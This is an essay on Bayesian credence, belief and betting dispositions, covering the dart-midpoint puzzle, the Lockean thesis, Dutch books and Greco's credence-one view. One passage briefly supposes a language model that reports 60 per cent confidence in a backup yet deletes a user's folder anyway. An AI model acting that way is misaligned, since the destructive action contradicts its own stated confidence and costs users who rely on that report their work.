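# Credence one and betting dispositions: should an AI system's confidence track its actions?

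## The puzzle of equal confidence and unequal bets

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, which is anything that can be true or false, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Philosophers represent credences by numbers from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 is the highest possible confidence that the proposition is true, and a credence of 0 is the highest possible confidence that it is false. Jackson (2020), in *The relationship between belief and credence*, gives the examples of a credence of about 0.9999 that one and one make two and a credence of about 0.9 that the next day will be sunny.

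Credences are basic to Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how confident people should be and how new evidence should change their confidence. Most Bayesians hold that credences should behave like probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person's credences in a set of alternatives, exactly one of which must be true, should never be negative and should add up to 1. Someone with credence 0.9 in sunshine should therefore have credence 0.1 in no sunshine.

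Outright belief has no such scale. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. On the usual picture, a person can only believe a proposition, disbelieve it, or withhold judgement. Someone may believe both that one and one make two and that tomorrow will be sunny, but be much surer of the sum. Saying that they believe both leaves out this difference in confidence, which credences capture. It is harder to say whether credences also leave out something that belief captures, and much of what follows depends on the answer.

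Both attitudes show up in what people do, and betting is the example that philosophers reach for, because a bet has a price. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Let *x* be a person's credence in rain. The expected value of the bet is the average of its possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by the person's credence that it will come about:

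*x* × £1 + (1 − *x*) × £0 = £*x*

With a credence of 0.8, the bet has an expected value of 80p, since it pays a pound or nothing. That figure lets us compare the bet with other options. At a price of 70p it looks like a good buy, with an expected gain of 10p (the break-even credence at that price is 0.7). In what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a toy version of the general principle, it is acceptable for a person whose credence in a proposition is *a* to pay up to $100 × *a* for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true.

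A betting disposition is an agent's tendency to accept or refuse a bet at given stakes if someone offers it. A person who has never gambled still has betting dispositions, just as a glass that never falls is still fragile.

Confidence also shows in speech. To assert something is to claim "that something is the case" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). A flat assertion, such as "The train leaves at six", does this without a "probably", an "I think" or a number. "The train very likely leaves at six" and "I'm 95 per cent sure it leaves at six" are hedged. The difference matters in conversation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, a hearer may answer an assertion with "How do you know?", either to learn the speaker's grounds or to challenge the speaker's right to make the claim, and people rarely consider the question inappropriate.

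### The dart and the two tickets

In ordinary cases, confidence, belief, assertion and action go together. A person who is very sure that the train leaves at six will usually believe it, say it and plan the afternoon around it. The puzzle arises when confidence is already as high as it can be, yet a difference in behaviour seems to remain.

Suppose an ideally sharp dart lands on exactly one point of a line, at random, so that stretches of equal length have equal probability. If probabilities are ordinary real numbers, the probability that it hits the exact midpoint is 0. The stretch around the midpoint that makes up one thousandth of the line has probability 1/1000, and in general a stretch of 1/*n* has probability 1/*n*. The midpoint lies inside all of these stretches, so the probability of hitting it is no greater than 1/*n*, however large *n* is, and 0 is the only non-negative real number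 that small. The argument is adapted from Easwaran (2014), *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, which considers the probability that a dart hits the vertical line cutting a dart board precisely in half.

The dart will therefore miss the midpoint with probability one, but it could still land there. The midpoint is no harder to hit than any other point, each of which also has probability zero by the same reasoning, and the dart is going to hit one point on the line.

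Now compare two propositions:

- The dart will miss the exact midpoint.
- The dart will either hit the exact midpoint or miss it.

The dart has probability one of missing the midpoint, and probability one of either hitting or missing it. A thinker who knows the set-up, and whose credences follow the probabilities, has credence one in each. Suppose this thinker can choose one of two free tickets. The miss ticket pays $1 if the dart misses the midpoint. The either-way ticket pays $1 whether the dart hits the midpoint or misses it. A third ticket, which pays only on a hit, is useful for comparison.

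| Ticket | Dart misses the midpoint (probability 1) | Dart hits the midpoint (probability 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss ticket | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Either-way ticket | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Midpoint ticket | $0 | $1 | $0 |

The miss ticket and the either-way ticket have exactly the same expected value. Many people would still take the either-way ticket, because only the miss ticket can fail to pay.

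The preference is peculiar because it appears only when the thinker has to pick one ticket and picking is free. It does not show up in prices. If the either-way ticket costs a tenth of a cent and the miss ticket is still free, the miss ticket has the higher expected value, by exactly that amount. Anyone who measured this thinker's credences by asking for the highest acceptable price would get one dollar for both tickets and find no difference between the two propositions.

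Not everyone prefers the either-way ticket to the miss ticket. The either-way ticket amounts to the miss ticket plus the midpoint ticket, so anyone who prefers it must see some reason to own the midpoint ticket. Pruss (2022), in *Dominance and infinite lotteries*, discusses a nearly identical game, which pays a dollar if a dart lands on the exact centre, and regards it as quite rational to value the game at zero and not bother to play. Easwaran allows for the opposite reaction, that a bet that costs nothing, can win and cannot lose may count as favourable even though its expected value is zero.

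It is unclear what a thinker who chooses the either-way ticket believes about the dart. If the thinker believes it will miss, then they should expect the miss ticket to pay, and it is odd to care that the other ticket would also pay in a case they believe won't arise. If the thinker does not quite believe it will miss, then even the highest credence is not enough for belief. It is also unclear what the thinker may say. "The dart will almost certainly miss" sounds right, and "the dart will miss" sounds to some people like a slight overstatement, though no credence would express that reservation.

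### Dominance, regularity and the Lockean thesis

Philosophers discuss cases like this one with a small stock of technical terms.

One option strictly dominates another if it does better in every possible case. For example, a sure $2 strictly dominates a sure $1. Pruss gives the example of a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a wager that pays 1/*n* units of value if ticket *n* wins. The wager pays something whichever ticket wins, so it strictly dominates having nothing.

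One option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The either-way ticket weakly dominates the miss ticket, since both pay the same on a miss and only the either-way ticket pays on a hit. A person who is indifferent between the two tickets therefore fails to prefer a weakly dominant option, which is milder than being indifferent between nothing and Pruss's wager.

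Whether one ticket dominates the other depends on which cases are on the list, and the probabilities don't determine which list is right. The game theory paper *Weak Dominance* (2014) defines dominance relative to a given set of things that the other players might do. If we remove the dart's hit from the list because it has probability zero, the two tickets pay the same in every remaining case, so neither dominates. If we keep it, the either-way ticket dominates.

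Regularity requires an agent to give a credence above zero to every possibility it leaves open. Pruss (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, states it as the thesis that an ideal agent gives probability zero only to impossible propositions, and names the infinitely thin dart as an obvious problem for it. The thinker described above violates regularity by leaving the hit open but giving it credence zero.

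Easwaran and the Stanford Encyclopedia define "left open" differently. For Easwaran, a possibility is open to a thinker who is not certain that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition includes every logically consistent proposition, which is a much wider class because a person can be certain of many things that logic alone does not settle. The possibility that the dart hits the midpoint is open in both senses.

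The Lockean thesis is the view that to believe a proposition is to have a credence in it at or above some threshold. Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, describes the threshold as a number below 1 that might vary with the situation of the believer or of whoever is describing the believer. Jackson calls this claim about what belief is "the threshold view" and uses "the Lockean thesis" for a claim about rationality, that people ought to believe what they rationally have high credence in.

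On the Lockean thesis, the dart thinker believes that the dart will miss, wherever the threshold lies, because credence one is above every threshold. Weatherson points out that anyone who accepts the thesis is also committed to a form of regularity, on which every possibility that a person's beliefs do not exclude gets credence above zero. Suppose a thinker's beliefs leave it open that some proposition is false. Then the thinker does not believe the proposition, so on the Lockean thesis the thinker's credence in it is below the threshold and therefore below one. The thinker's credence that the proposition is false is then above zero. The thesis therefore rules out a thinker who has credence one that the dart will miss but whose beliefs leave a hit open.

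### Three questions

It is easy to run together several things that one might want to know about the dart thinker.

Whether credence one amounts to belief is a question about the thinker's state of mind, and it would arise even for someone who never spoke or placed a bet. The Lockean thesis implies that it does. If it does not, two people could both have the highest possible credence in a proposition while only one of them believed it, and some further fact about them would have to account for the difference.

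*Does credence one license flat assertion?* This question is about what the thinker may say to others, and its answer need not follow from the answer about belief. Someone might hold that the thinker believes the dart will miss but still ought to say "almost certainly", because if a hearer asked "How do you know?", the thinker could only cite a probability.

*Must what an agent says about its confidence match what it would stake?* Suppose the thinker says "100 per cent" about both propositions and then picks the either-way ticket. The choice is consistent with the report, because those numbers give the tickets equal expected value, but it also reveals a difference that the report left out. In other cases a mismatch can be much more obvious. A person who claims to be 95 per cent sure of rain, cares only about the money, and refuses to pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains has either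 misreported a credence or made a poor choice.

People often assume that a person's stated confidence matches their choices, but this is awkward to test in humans. Someone who has just said "95 per cent" remembers saying it, and may bet accordingly just to avoid looking foolish. The test is easy to set up with a language model, a computer program that produces text piece by piece, computing at each step how probable each possible next piece is. A researcher can ask the model how likely a proposition is, and the number it gives is its stated confidence. The researcher can then open a separate conversation, in which the model has no record of that number, and offer it a choice whose outcome depends on the same proposition. Neither answer can have influenced the other, and the researcher can repeat the test thousands of times with different propositions and stakes.

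A model's stated confidence may not fit its choices. The model produces each as text in response to a different prompt, and whether a single state of confidence lies behind both is disputed. This matters in practice because people now use such models to carry out tasks as well as to answer questions. Suppose a model tells a user that it is 99 per cent sure a folder has a backup but, in another conversation with the same evidence, declines to delete the original. The two responses may be consistent if deleting the folder would save only a little disk space and a mistake could destroy a year's work. But suppose the model says 60 per cent and deletes the folder anyway. A user who relied on that figure to predict that the model would leave the folder alone has then lost the work, or still has it only because there happened to be a backup.

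## What a willingness to bet shows about confidence

Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, turned the idea of measuring confidence with bets into a theory of credence. Ramsey discussed it in a 1926 essay, "Truth and Probability", and de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The theory reverses the usual expected-value calculation, working out a person's credence from the price they put on a bet. If 80 cents is the most someone would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also the least they would sell it for, their credence in rain is 0.8.

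*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares measuring credence through bets to weighing. We say that a lump of iron has a mass of 2 kg because it balances against two standard kilograms, even though no number is written inside it. Similarly, if a ticket pays $1 when a claim is true, a person will buy it at a low price and sell it at a high one, and their credence in the claim is the price in dollars at which they are equally willing to do either. For tickets with other prizes, we divide that price by the prize to get the betting quotient. Someone whose balancing price is $40 for a ticket that pays $50 has a betting quotient of 0.8.

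If a credence were a feeling of conviction rather than a disposition to bet, it would be hard to see why its strength should obey the laws of probability or guide anyone's choices. De Finetti thought that a quantity not defined in terms of something observable stayed at "the level of verbal diarrhoea" (quoted in Christensen 1996, *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*).

### Definition, measurement and support

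The betting account has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest defines credence as a betting disposition, so having a credence of 0.8 just means being disposed to buy and sell bets at that price. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, class this as a form of operationalism, the view that a scientific quantity is whatever a certain procedure measures.

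On the measurement view, a betting price is distinct from a credence but is a good guide to it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared bets with thermometers, which are reliable within a certain range but don't work outside it. Ramsey seems to have held a similar view. He called the method of proposing bets "fundamentally sound" but thought it inexact and not general enough.

The weakest version is that credences support betting dispositions. If someone has a high credence in rain, wants money and doesn't object to gambling, it is reasonable for them to buy a ticket that pays out if it rains. Weatherson prefers this looser connection because he thinks mental states and behavioural dispositions "aren't that tightly linked".

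The three versions have different implications for someone who refuses to bet at all. If credences are betting dispositions, this person has no credences. On the measurement view, they may well have credences, but we can't measure them through bets. If credences only support betting dispositions, the case isn't strange, and we can look for whatever is stopping the person from betting.

### The break-even credence

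All three versions rely on the same arithmetic. Take a bet that wins an amount *W* if a proposition is true and loses an amount *L* if it is false, and let *p* be the agent's credence in the proposition. The expected value of the bet is

*p* × *W* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

The bet is worth taking if this is at least zero, which means that *p* × *W* must be at least *L* − *p* × *L*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*W* + *L*) ≥ *L*, and so

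*p* ≥ *L*/(*W* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even credence. For someone buying a ticket, it equals the betting quotient, because *L* is the price and *W* + *L* is the prize.

Now suppose that the possible gain, *W*, is $1 and the possible loss, *L*, is $10,000. The break-even credence is 10,000/10,001, or just over 0.9999. A credence of 0.99 is high by everyday standards, but it gives this bet an expected value of minus $99.01. To at least break even on average, the chance of being wrong can be no greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*), or one in 10,001.

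The confidence needed to accept a bet, *L*/(*W* + *L*), is below 1 whenever there is something to win and the loss is finite, so someone with credence one always has enough confidence to accept. Their credence that they will lose is zero, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the expected value, which is *W*. For example, a thinker with credence one that a dart will miss the midpoint should stake a million dollars on a miss to win a cent.

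Few people would accept odds like that on anything they ordinarily take for granted, such as the year they were born. Weatherson uses this to argue against equating belief with credence one, because rational people would then have very few beliefs. The argument holds even if credences only support betting dispositions rather than being identical to them.

### Money, nerves and scruples

The formula assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. Daniel Bernoulli, an eighteenth-century Swiss mathematician, observed that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man. He proposed that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value.

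An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how the diminishing value of money affects betting prices. A person who owns just £1, and values money logarithmically, as Bernoulli proposed, has credence 1/2 in rain and can pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. The expected payoff is 50p, but the person should refuse, because dropping to 60p would hurt them slightly more than rising to £1.60 would help. The most they should pay is about 38p (the price *x*, in pounds, for which (2 − *x*)(1 − *x*) = 1). An observer who treated that price as the person's credence would put their credence at 0.38 rather than 0.5. Someone with the same credence and £1,000 would pay almost exactly 50p.

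Need can also raise the price a person will pay for a bet. The same textbook describes someone at a bus stop with £1.50 who needs £1.70 for the fare and would otherwise have to walk for 50 minutes in the rain. A stranger offers to take the £1.50, toss a coin and pay back £1.70 on heads. It makes sense to accept, even though it means paying 88 per cent of the prize for an even chance of winning it.

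We can repair the formula by letting *W* and *L* stand for how much the gain and the loss matter to the agent. But then we need those values to work out the credence, and our only evidence is the agent's choices, which depend on both the values and the credence. Ramsey compared the problem to "separating two different co-operating forces".

Some people also dislike risk itself, apart from what the money would buy them, and others enjoy the excitement. People who object to gambling on principle will refuse any ticket at any price, but they can still be fairly sure that it will rain and take an umbrella.

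### When the offer interferes

Rabinowicz and Eriksson see a more fundamental difficulty, which they call the problem of interference. A person decides whether to bet after getting the chance, and that chance, or the bet itself, may change how likely the proposition is. In their example, someone fairly confident of falling asleep tonight might bet on it and then lie awake trying to win. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a simpler case, a bet that I will buy no bets today. I may be nearly certain of that now, but I would lose the bet by buying it.

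In other cases the offer itself is evidence. If a bookmaker who may know more than I do is keen to sell me a ticket on a horse, I have reason to lower my credence that the horse will win. If the bookmaker instead asks me to agree to a price before revealing whether I will buy or sell, I have no reason to change my credence in either direction. But I would still be unwise to agree to the price that matches my credence, because the bookmaker will probably pick the side that is bad for me.

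Rabinowicz and Eriksson also discuss an example from Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb. Suppose I'm offered a bet that a fair coin will land heads, and I know the bet will use fake money if it does. My credence in heads is still 1/2, but I shouldn't take the bet at even odds, since I could lose real money but only win fake money.

An agent's decision to bet therefore depends on a more complicated credence than the one we wanted to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, which gives the full argument, describes it as the agent's credence, supposing they have the opportunity to bet, that the proposition would be true if they bet on it. This equals their plain credence in the proposition only if neither the opportunity nor the bet makes a difference.

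According to the textbook, this trouble arises only for a small, special class of propositions. Rabinowicz and Eriksson disagree. They argue that an offer could in principle carry information about anything, so propositions have no safe range like a thermometer's. They are right that the trouble can arise for any subject, but this matters less for measurement than they suggest. If someone knows that a coin toss settles whether they receive an offer and on what terms, the offer gives them no information about the proposition.

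Interference is a more serious problem for the definition. Defenders of the definition can reply that a disposition may exist even if something always prevents it from being triggered. An electrical wire is disposed to conduct when touched, even if a circuit-breaker would cut the current at that moment. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this reply attractive, but they also find it strange, because this kind of interference makes sense as an exception for one wire but would have to be the rule for betting dispositions.

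### A monk with no preferences

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's best-known case against reducing credences to bets involves a Zen monk who has no preferences. The monk can still be more confident that it will rain than that it will snow. But since he doesn't care whether he wins or loses, he has no more reason to choose a ticket on rain than a ticket on snow, and his attitude to every bet is the same. His credences therefore can't be his betting dispositions, because he has different credences in rain and snow but the same disposition to bet on each.

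Christensen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Philosophers who think that credences *should* obey the laws of probability must admit that they sometimes don't. A person might be very confident that it will rain but less confident that it will rain or snow. This person has one credence without another that should accompany it, and Christensen sees no reason why someone could not also have a credence without the preference between bets that should accompany it.

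In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott defends preference-based accounts of credence against both kinds of objection, and thinks philosophers are too quick to dismiss such accounts. But even a successful defence would not bring back the definition in terms of $1 tickets, because an account can tie credences to preferences in general without equating credences with prices.

### Dutch books

The well-known Dutch book argument about credences seems to depend on a tight link between credence and betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, a person might have credence 0.6 that it is raining and also 0.6 that it is not. At those credences, 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is raining, and also for a ticket that pays £1 if it is not. The two tickets together cost £1.20 and exactly one will pay, so a person who buys both loses 20p whatever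 the weather.

The Dutch book theorem generalises the example. If betting quotients violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side. Roughly stated, a converse theorem shows that no set of bets guarantees such a loss if the quotients obey the laws.

The risk of losing money doesn't by itself show that people should obey the laws of probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, people who break those laws could refuse to bet, or might never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. They could even make money. If the person in the example sells both tickets instead of buying them, they take in £1.20 and pay out £1.

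The best betting quotient to name also doesn't always match the most reasonable credence. Suppose someone has to name a betting quotient for a statement they know is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any quotient strictly between 0 and 1 exposes them to a sure loss, so they may do better to pick 0 or 1 and hope they are right. Moderate confidence in the statement would still be more reasonable.

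Christensen gives the Dutch book argument a "depragmatized" reading that does not depend on anyone losing money. A credence *sanctions* certain bets as fair. If a person has credence 2/3 in a proposition, then other things being equal they should regard it as fair to stake $200 on it against a bookmaker's $100, since $200 is 2/3 of the $300 total. They might still have good reasons not to take the bet. But if someone can work out by reasoning alone how to exploit a set of odds for a sure gain, there is something wrong with those odds and with any single set of credences that sanctions them all.

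The flaw in the rain example is having a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and the loss of 20p only reveals it. Zen monks with those credences would have the same flaw. Christensen does not present this argument as conclusive, because it relies on intuitions about which bets a credence makes fair.

I find this the most plausible way to connect credences with bets, because it allows for people who don't make the bets their credences justify. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of rain but won't pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains can still have that credence, but we can reasonably ask why they won't buy the ticket.

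### Credences by comparison

If prices don't define credences, we need another account of what makes a credence 2/3 rather than some other number. Weatherson finds one in a passing remark of Ramsey's, which uses comparisons of confidence instead of bets. Suppose an agent is equally confident in three propositions, *q*, *r* and *s*, exactly one of which must be true. For example, *q*, *r* and *s* might be that the next ball drawn from a bag will be red, white and blue, respectively. To have credence 2/3 in a proposition *p* is to be exactly as confident in *p* as in "*q* or *r*", which in this example means that the ball will be red or white.

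The method extends to any fraction. To have a credence of 95/100 in rain, an agent must be as confident of rain as of drawing a number from 1 to 95 out of a hundred numbered balls. A monk without preferences could meet this condition.

De Finetti also tried to build credences out of comparisons, by placing conditions on how a person ranks propositions by confidence. For example, someone who is more confident that Bob is German than that he is French should also be more confident that Bob is German or Russian than that he is French or Russian. If a ranking meets de Finetti's conditions and one more that he missed, exactly one assignment of probabilities matches it. But the conditions require a person to be able to compare any two propositions, which Weatherson finds implausible. He instead represents a less complete ranking by a set of probability functions. The person is then more confident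 in one proposition than in another if every function in the set gives the first a higher probability.

We can also compare someone's confidence in two propositions by asking which they would rather bet on. Christensen quotes Mark Kaplan's principle that reason requires people to prefer a gamble on one proposition to a like gamble on another if and only if they are more confident in the first. For example, we could offer someone the choice between $100 if it rains and $100 if the ball is red or white. The prizes are the same and neither bet costs anything, so it no longer matters how much they value an extra dollar.

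The choice between the two dart tickets has this form, and it raises some difficulty for Kaplan's principle. If the thinker prefers the either-way ticket, the principle implies that they are more confident that the dart will hit or miss the midpoint than that it will miss. No ordinary probability function can match that ranking and also give both propositions probability one. Perhaps people can make finer distinctions of confidence than ordinary probabilities can represent. Or perhaps the thinker is equally confident in both propositions and uses weak dominance to break the tie, in which case the principle is wrong about this choice.

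### What a pattern of choices can show

Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest replacing the betting account with a functional one, on which beliefs are states that track the truth and guide behaviour. Anything we do without being sure how it will turn out is a bet in a loose sense, so betting dispositions are related to credences. But they don't fully capture credences, which also affect emotions, inferences and even performance. For example, confident learners may drive better in their driving test because they are calm.

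A single refused bet is weak evidence about a person's confidence. Someone who turns down a bet that could win $1 or lose $10,000 may have a credence of only 0.99. But they may also have refused because losing $10,000 would ruin them, because they never gamble, or because they wonder why a stranger is offering such a bet.

We can tell these explanations apart by looking at more choices. Suppose a person accepts bets on a proposition when the break-even credence is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and refuses when it is 0.9 or 0.95. A credence between 0.8 and 0.9 would explain this, but a general objection to gambling would not, because they would then have refused every bet. If they switch at the same point when all the sums are ten times larger, the diminishing value of money probably has little effect. If they are also willing to bet against the proposition at suitable odds, distrust of whoever is offering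 the bets is a less likely explanation. Christensen accepts that preferences can be a good way to measure credences, as long as we do not expect perfect accuracy, and notes that such imperfection is typical of respectable measurement in science.

Credence one is harder to establish than any other credence, because every bet has a break-even credence below one. Someone who stakes $10,000 to win $1 gives evidence of a credence of at least about 0.9999, but they would have made the same choice with a credence of 0.99999. Larger stakes raise the minimum without bringing it to one. But refusing a bet with a finite loss is evidence against credence one, if the person refused because they doubted the proposition.

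## Belief as credence one and belief as credence above a threshold

On the simplest account of how belief and credence fit together, believing a proposition involves having credence one in it, the highest possible credence. Someone who refuses a bet because they doubt the proposition doesn't have credence one in it, so on this account they don't believe it either. Greco defends this account in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* and calls it the simple view.

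Greco uses "belief" for a state that feels just like knowing to the person in it. This is stronger than what people usually express with "I believe". If you ask whether the bank is open on Saturdays, "Yes, I believe" is a more cautious answer than "Yes".

The simple view makes it easy to explain why beliefs should be consistent. If two propositions each have probability one, so does the proposition that both are true. So if people's credences obey the laws of probability, and they have credence one in everything they believe, no two of their beliefs can contradict each other.

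The limits of human minds give another reason to accept the view. Nobody deciding whether to take an umbrella can weigh every way the day might go. The forecast might be a year old, or a thief might have taken the umbrella. People ignore nearly all of these possibilities and divide the rest into rain and no rain, with a credence of perhaps 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. On Greco's picture, a person's beliefs determine which possibilities they consider, and their credences are how likely they take each of those possibilities to be. These credences add up to 1, so a proposition that is true in every possibility the person considers has credence one, even if they have no special feeling of certainty about it.

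### A bet on the time

The obvious objection, based on extreme bets, is that the simple view leaves people with almost no beliefs. In Greco's version, someone glances at a computer screen and reports that it is 9:55, which looks like an ordinary belief. A stranger then offers them a bet in which they win a penny if it is 9:55 and die if it isn't. They refuse because the clock might be slow.

Roger Clarke replied in 2013 that credence one is relative to the alternatives a person takes seriously in a context, and Greco agrees. Before the offer, the person doesn't take seriously the possibility that the clock is slow, so they have credence one that it is 9:55. The offer gives them a reason to take that possibility seriously, and their credence falls below one. The refusal shows only that they don't believe it is 9:55 once they have heard the offer.

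This can look ad hoc, so Greco looks for support outside the debate about belief and credence. One example, from the philosopher Jack Marley-Payne, is a tennis player who can't explain what she does. Her play suggests she believes that a cross-court shot will wrong-foot her opponent, but what she says about her play suggests otherwise. Perhaps she believes it for the purpose of playing but not for the purpose of talking. Similarly, someone might believe for most purposes that it is 9:55, but not for the purpose of staking their life on it. The example gives only limited support because, as Greco admits, the tennis player's belief doesn't depend on what is at stake.

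Some children playing a board game tell a newcomer that a die can only land on one of its six faces. The newcomer offers each child a nickel if it does, but if it balances on an edge, the children must hand over their savings and half of everything they ever earn. One child says that it might land on an edge, and the group stops taking for granted that it won't, although they have learned nothing new about dice. Philosophers of language commonly describe a conversation as starting from a shared list of possibilities that can grow or shrink. Greco thinks a person's private list can change for the same sort of reason.

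Greco's best argument is about learning. Suppose a friend tells me that a party starts at 8, and I accept this. Later I remember that it is a surprise party, so being late would be a disaster, and I check the invitation. On Greco's account, my credence that the party starts at 8 rose to one when my friend told me, and fell when I saw how much depended on it. If my credence never reached one, I must have been keeping track of the chance that my friend was wrong, the chance that I misheard, and so on, and adjusting all of these whenever I learned something. But belief was supposed to save us that work. The argument has force only against philosophers who think both that belief exists to save effort and that people have credences below one in what they believe.

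Clarke's reply requires more than standard Bayesian learning, in which a person's new credence in *p* after learning *e* is their old credence in *p* given *e*. If the old credence in *p* was one, the new credence is also one, whatever *e* was, as long as the old credence in *e* was above zero. So a bet can't lower a credence from one through ordinary learning, and Greco has to allow that people can also undo what they have learned.

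The reply also changes what a bet can measure. If an offer of extreme odds lowers a person's credence, we can infer from their answer only what their credence was after the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson's problem of interference then affects almost everything that people believe. Credence one also implies much less about betting, namely that someone would bet at any odds if they went on ignoring the same possibilities.

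### The Lockean thesis and conjunctions

The Lockean thesis avoids these problems by requiring only that credence exceed some threshold below one. Richard Foley named it in 1992 after the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, some of whose remarks suggest the idea. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the person at the computer has a credence of 0.999 that it is 9:55. They believe that it is 9:55, and they are also right to refuse to stake their life on it for a penny, because the break-even credence for that bet is far higher than 0.999. Hearing the offer doesn't have to change their belief or their credence.

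The thesis has an awkward consequence for people who hold more than one belief. Suppose the threshold is still 0.9, and a host has a credence of 0.93 that Ann will come to dinner and a credence of 0.93 that Bill will. If the two are independent, the host's credence that both will come should be

0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649

or about 0.865. The host therefore believes that Ann will come and believes that Bill will come, but doesn't believe that Ann and Bill will come. This would be a strange state to be in while counting chairs.

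Independence simplifies the arithmetic, but the problem can arise without it. The host has a doubt of 0.07 about each guest. If Ann and Bill would only ever stay away on different nights, the doubts add up to 0.14 and the credence that both will come is 0.86. If they always come or stay away together, it is 0.93, and the problem disappears. Raising the threshold doesn't help in general, because the square of any number between 0 and 1 is smaller than the number itself. With a threshold of 0.99, if two independent propositions each have a credence of exactly 0.99, their conjunction has a credence of 0.9801.

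On the Lockean thesis, a person can accept an argument's premises and its validity, yet object to its conclusion, without any confusion. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, regards this as a serious fault and quotes Robert Stalnaker in support. Stalnaker thought that a person could object to a premise or to the argument's validity, but couldn't intelligibly accept both and then object to the conclusion.

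Lockeans can answer with the preface paradox, in which a careful author believes every statement in a long book but also expects the book to contain a mistake somewhere. That seems sensible, even though the author then doesn't believe the conjunction of all the statements. Weatherson replies that the paradox would at most show that such cases are possible, while the Lockean thesis makes them common. But the author's position is fairly ordinary, and anyone who has filled in a long tax form may be in it. The case of the host and the chairs is harder for Lockeans to explain, since the host has only two guests to keep in mind.

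### Beliefs as bets

We can use a Lockean's beliefs to predict their bets. With a threshold of 0.9, a Lockean has a credence of at least 0.9 in everything they believe, so they should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the believed proposition is true. This gives us a test for a set of beliefs. Some assignment of probabilities gives every belief in the set at least 0.9 if and only if no combination of these purchases guarantees a loss.

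In a lottery with three tickets, exactly one of which will win, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose should pay $2.70 for three bets. Two of the tickets will lose, so the bets will pay back $2, a guaranteed loss of 70 cents. No Lockean with this threshold can have all three beliefs. But with a hundred tickets, the hundred bets cost $90 and pay back $99. Adding the belief that one ticket will win brings the cost to $90.90 and the payout to $100. These 101 beliefs can't all be true, but nobody can use them to guarantee that the believer loses money.

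We can extend the test to propositions a person doesn't believe. A Lockean's credence in these is below 0.9, so they should be willing to sell a $1 ticket on any of them for 90 cents. Someone who doesn't believe that it will either rain or not rain would sell that ticket for 90 cents, certainly have to pay out $1, and lose 10 cents. If no combination of purchases and sales guarantees a loss, the person's whole set of beliefs fits the Lockean thesis, except possibly for propositions with a credence of exactly 0.9.

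The Lockean view ties belief to betting much less tightly than the simple view seemed to. If the threshold is 0.9, someone who believes a claim is disposed to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, but may or may not be willing to pay 99 cents.

Why should anyone have a belief whenever their credence passes some number? Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the thesis from the idea that a rational person tries to have accurate beliefs. Suppose that a true belief earns a positive score *T*, a false belief gets a negative score *F*, and having no belief scores 0. For a person whose credence in *p* is *c*, the expected score from believing *p* is

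*c* × *T* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

Suppose a true belief scores *T*, a false belief scores *F*, which is negative, and having no belief scores zero. For someone with credence *c* in *p*, believing *p* has an expected score of *cT* + (1 − *c*)*F*. This is better than having no belief when *c* is greater than −*F*/(*T* − *F*), which is also the break-even credence for a bet that wins *T* or loses −*F*. Dorst calls believing a proposition "an epistemic bet". If a true belief scores 1 and a false one −2, the threshold is 2/3. If a true belief still scores 1, a threshold of 0.9 requires a false one to score −9.

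The penalty for a false belief should be larger than the reward for a true one. Otherwise an agent could gain a net reward by believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, since one of the two beliefs is sure to be true.

The derivation treats each proposition as a separate bet, so the host has to decide separately whether to believe that Ann will come, that Bill will come, and that both will. Under Dorst's method, we can't start with a rule that people must believe the conjunctions of their beliefs, because every rule has to be derived from accuracy. Someone who finds that rule obvious will see the derivation as a reason to doubt that accuracy is all that matters.

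Dorst also lets the threshold vary with the proposition and the context. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. If someone asks, "Who do you think will win?", a natural answer is "I think Steve will," even though his chance of winning is only 0.48. Dorst suggests that the question reduces the penalty for a wrong answer. If the score for wrongly believing that a particular person will win rises from −2 to −0.923, the threshold drops from 2/3 to just below 0.48. On this view, beliefs are a person's best guesses in response to what matters in the context.

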